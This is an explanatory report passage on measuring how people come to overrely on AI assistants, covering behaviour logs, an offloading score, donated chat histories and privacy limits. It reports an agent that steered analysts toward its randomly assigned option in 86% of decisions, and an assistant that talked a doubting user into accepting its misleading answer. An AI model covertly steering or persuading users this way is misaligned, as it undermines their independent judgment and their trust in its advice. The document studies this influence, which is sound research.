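- **Copying and pasting.** In the trip task, people who overrelied more made five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less made one to three, and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
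- **Reading the task first.** Some people began by scrolling through the instructions or the article without touching the assistant. This never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back to the assistant.** In the ranking task, some people returned to its answer for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Those who overrelied less read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
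- **Rough or fine editing.** When summarising the article, some people scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and moved a large block of text, while others placed the cursor carefully and changed individual words.
- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Nine people paused for a long time over the ranking task, then typed and retyped questions to the assistant, but accepted its answer in the end.

Follow-up questions are not reliable evidence that a user is checking the assistant's answers. One participant told the assistant why he disagreed, and reported afterwards that "it convinced me". His record would show him questioning the answer, which is usually a good sign, but he had raised his doubts with the same assistant that had misled him.

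The first pattern follows partly from how overreliance was measured. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs from an assistant whose answers contain planted errors will almost inevitably end up with more errors. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before there is any answer to copy. It also resembles the first signal in the table above, since several people who overrelied less said they had formed a rough idea of their own before they asked.

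Liu and colleagues point out that people may also copy in a hurry because of the time limit, because they don't care about the task, or because they know too little to judge the answer. The software found 154 groups of similar stretches, of which 18 stood out, and each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks. The researchers say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so a company that used these patterns to flag its users would be going well beyond the evidence.

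The participants also described their strategies after each task, and some accounts matched the records well. One participant wrote that he had given the article to the assistant, asked for a summary and reviewed it roughly. Other accounts were vague, or described feelings about the assistant instead of what the person had done. Records are most useful where the accounts are vague, but the accounts help to tell whether a long pause was careful thought or a break.

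### When there is no wrong answer

Planted errors work only if there is a known right answer, and many of the analyst's decisions don't have one. For example, there may be two sensible ways to present a quarter's losses, and a record of her accepting the assistant's suggestion doesn't show whether she would have chosen it anyway.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which had been randomly assigned an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, they would have chosen it at most about half the time, assuming each option was equally likely to be assigned. Random assignment therefore shows an influence that no single analyst's record could, because each decision may look reasonable on its own.

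The result doesn't show that the analysts were dependent or that they chose badly. They may have thought the choice between two acceptable options wasn't worth arguing over. But if repeated every Friday for a year, such an influence could give the pension fund's memos a slant the analyst never chose. To track this influence in one user, a company could vary the suggestions at random over many months and see whether she follows them more and more often. She would have to agree first, and people who know the advice varies may well become more careful.

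### Counting the steps that AI saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of a task a person hands over. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and turns them into a list of steps. A language model then takes each step done with AI and replaces it with the steps that an average person would have needed to get the same result alone. If the person took n steps with AI, and the imagined version without it has m steps, then:

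offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

The score is therefore the share of the work that AI saved, from 0 to just under 1. Suppose the analyst's memo took 18 steps last January, and one of them, asking the assistant to find mistakes, replaced three steps by hand. Without AI, the memo would have taken 17 + 3 = 20 steps, so her score was (20 − 18) ÷ 20 = 0.1. This January the memo takes 8 steps, and one of them, getting the draft from the assistant, replaces 13. Without AI it would still take 7 + 13 = 20 steps, so her score is now (20 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.6, an increase that her answer of "once a week" did not show.

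To test the score, the researchers hired 40 experienced freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings for how mentally demanding the work was, at 3.63 and 3.56.

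This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it may seem, because both groups may have rated their effort correctly. People can hand over more of a task to keep a tight deadline from feeling more demanding. A fairer comparison would use a question about how the programmers had split the work with the tool. The researchers did ask about this after the task, but the only self-report they compared with the offloading score was the rating of mental demand.

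The score also has weaknesses as a measure of dependence. It compares each user with an average person, so it would stay at 0.6 whether the analyst could still write the memo alone in six hours or had forgotten how. Only an unaided test would show the difference. The score also counts every step equally, although working out an argument is much harder than pasting in a table. And the version without AI is a guess, though human judges found more than 85% of a sample of its steps plausible.

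A high offloading score isn't always bad either. Padmakumar and colleagues asked the programmers ten questions about how their own applications worked. Those with higher scores knew slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance among 40 people. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 people who had fairly high scores and good understanding. Five of these 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and the researchers suggest that they were learning from it. That is plausible, but the researchers chose these 11 after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation is weak evidence.

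### Linking records to answers

Usage records and surveys can fill some of each other's gaps if researchers can link them for the same people. OpenAI did this in its 2025 analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Researchers used software to scan more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

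The researchers needed both usage records and a survey to link heavy use to feeling dependent. The records don't show whether a heavy user feels dependent, and a survey of typical users would include very few of the people who send most of the emotional messages. But the researchers would have to repeat the survey to learn whether heavy use or the feeling of dependence came first.

Anthropic (2025) combined the two kinds of evidence on a smaller scale, using a survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and internal records of Claude Code use. In the later agent study, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could mean that staff had rightly come to trust a better tool, or that they had stopped looking closely and were lucky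 that it had improved. An interviewer can at least ask which explanation is right, though employees of the company that sells the tool may find it easier to say that their trust was justified.

### What one company cannot see

A company's records cover only its own product. If the analyst moves her outline requests to a rival assistant in June, the first company will see her use fall by half and may conclude that she has become more independent. Many people use more than one service, including most of the ChatGPT users who donated their histories to Sehgal and colleagues. Others have separate accounts for work and home.

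Companies can't always follow people within their own systems either. Many businesses build products on Claude through an interface that sends Anthropic separate requests, which Anthropic says it can't reliably group into sessions. If the pension fund bought such a product, Anthropic might process all of the analyst's memos without being able to tell that they came from the same person.

Researchers outside the companies can ask people to export and donate their chat histories. A donated history can cover several years, including the time before the person had heard of the study, so it is well suited to studying gradual change. It can also cover several services if the person exports their history from each one. But it starts when they opened the account, so it can't show how they worked before they had an assistant, and it lacks any conversations they have deleted.

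People who donate their chats may also differ from those who don't. In a study of Character.AI users, longer-term users were more likely to donate. Such a sample has too few people who tried the app and gave it up, so long attachments will look more typical than they are. Embarrassment may distort the sample in the other direction, because someone who talks to a companion about his marriage every night has more reason to keep his chats private than someone who asks for recipes.

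Even large donations of chat records can be hard to generalise from. Behnam and colleagues published the companion chats of ten consenting people, who had exchanged 27,218 messages with the companion over periods of up to 120 days. Two of the ten relationships account for 73% of the messages. The collection is a valuable record of those two people, but an average over all the messages would mostly describe them.

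### Privacy and control

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for research on gradual dependence than for most other research on AI use. Researchers have to follow one person's requests over time to see, for example, that someone who first asked for help with spreadsheets now asks for advice about her marriage. A year of requests can reveal much more than a single request for a recipe, including the person's illnesses, debts and quarrels, and those of a husband or boss who never agreed to take part.

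To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers have software sort the conversations and summarise them in groups, so that they see patterns instead of individual chats. But this also prevents them from reading a doubtful conversation to check the software's work. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. Alternatively, a program on the user's own computer could count the five signals and send researchers only the monthly totals. The conversations would stay with the user, but the researchers would have to trust the program's counts.

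For now, the companies hold most of the evidence about their own customers. They decide which questions to study with it, how long to keep it and what to publish. Publishing could hurt them, because a finding that customers can no longer manage without a product might worry both regulators and customers. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including the higher ratings for risky conversations and the 86% of decisions that went the agent's way, but outsiders can't tell what any company has found and not published.

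Sharma and colleagues released the instructions they gave the model that rated the conversations, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own users. An independent team would need donated chats or a company's permission. The analyst can check her own use more easily, by scrolling back through her chat history to see what she asked for before the bad week in April.
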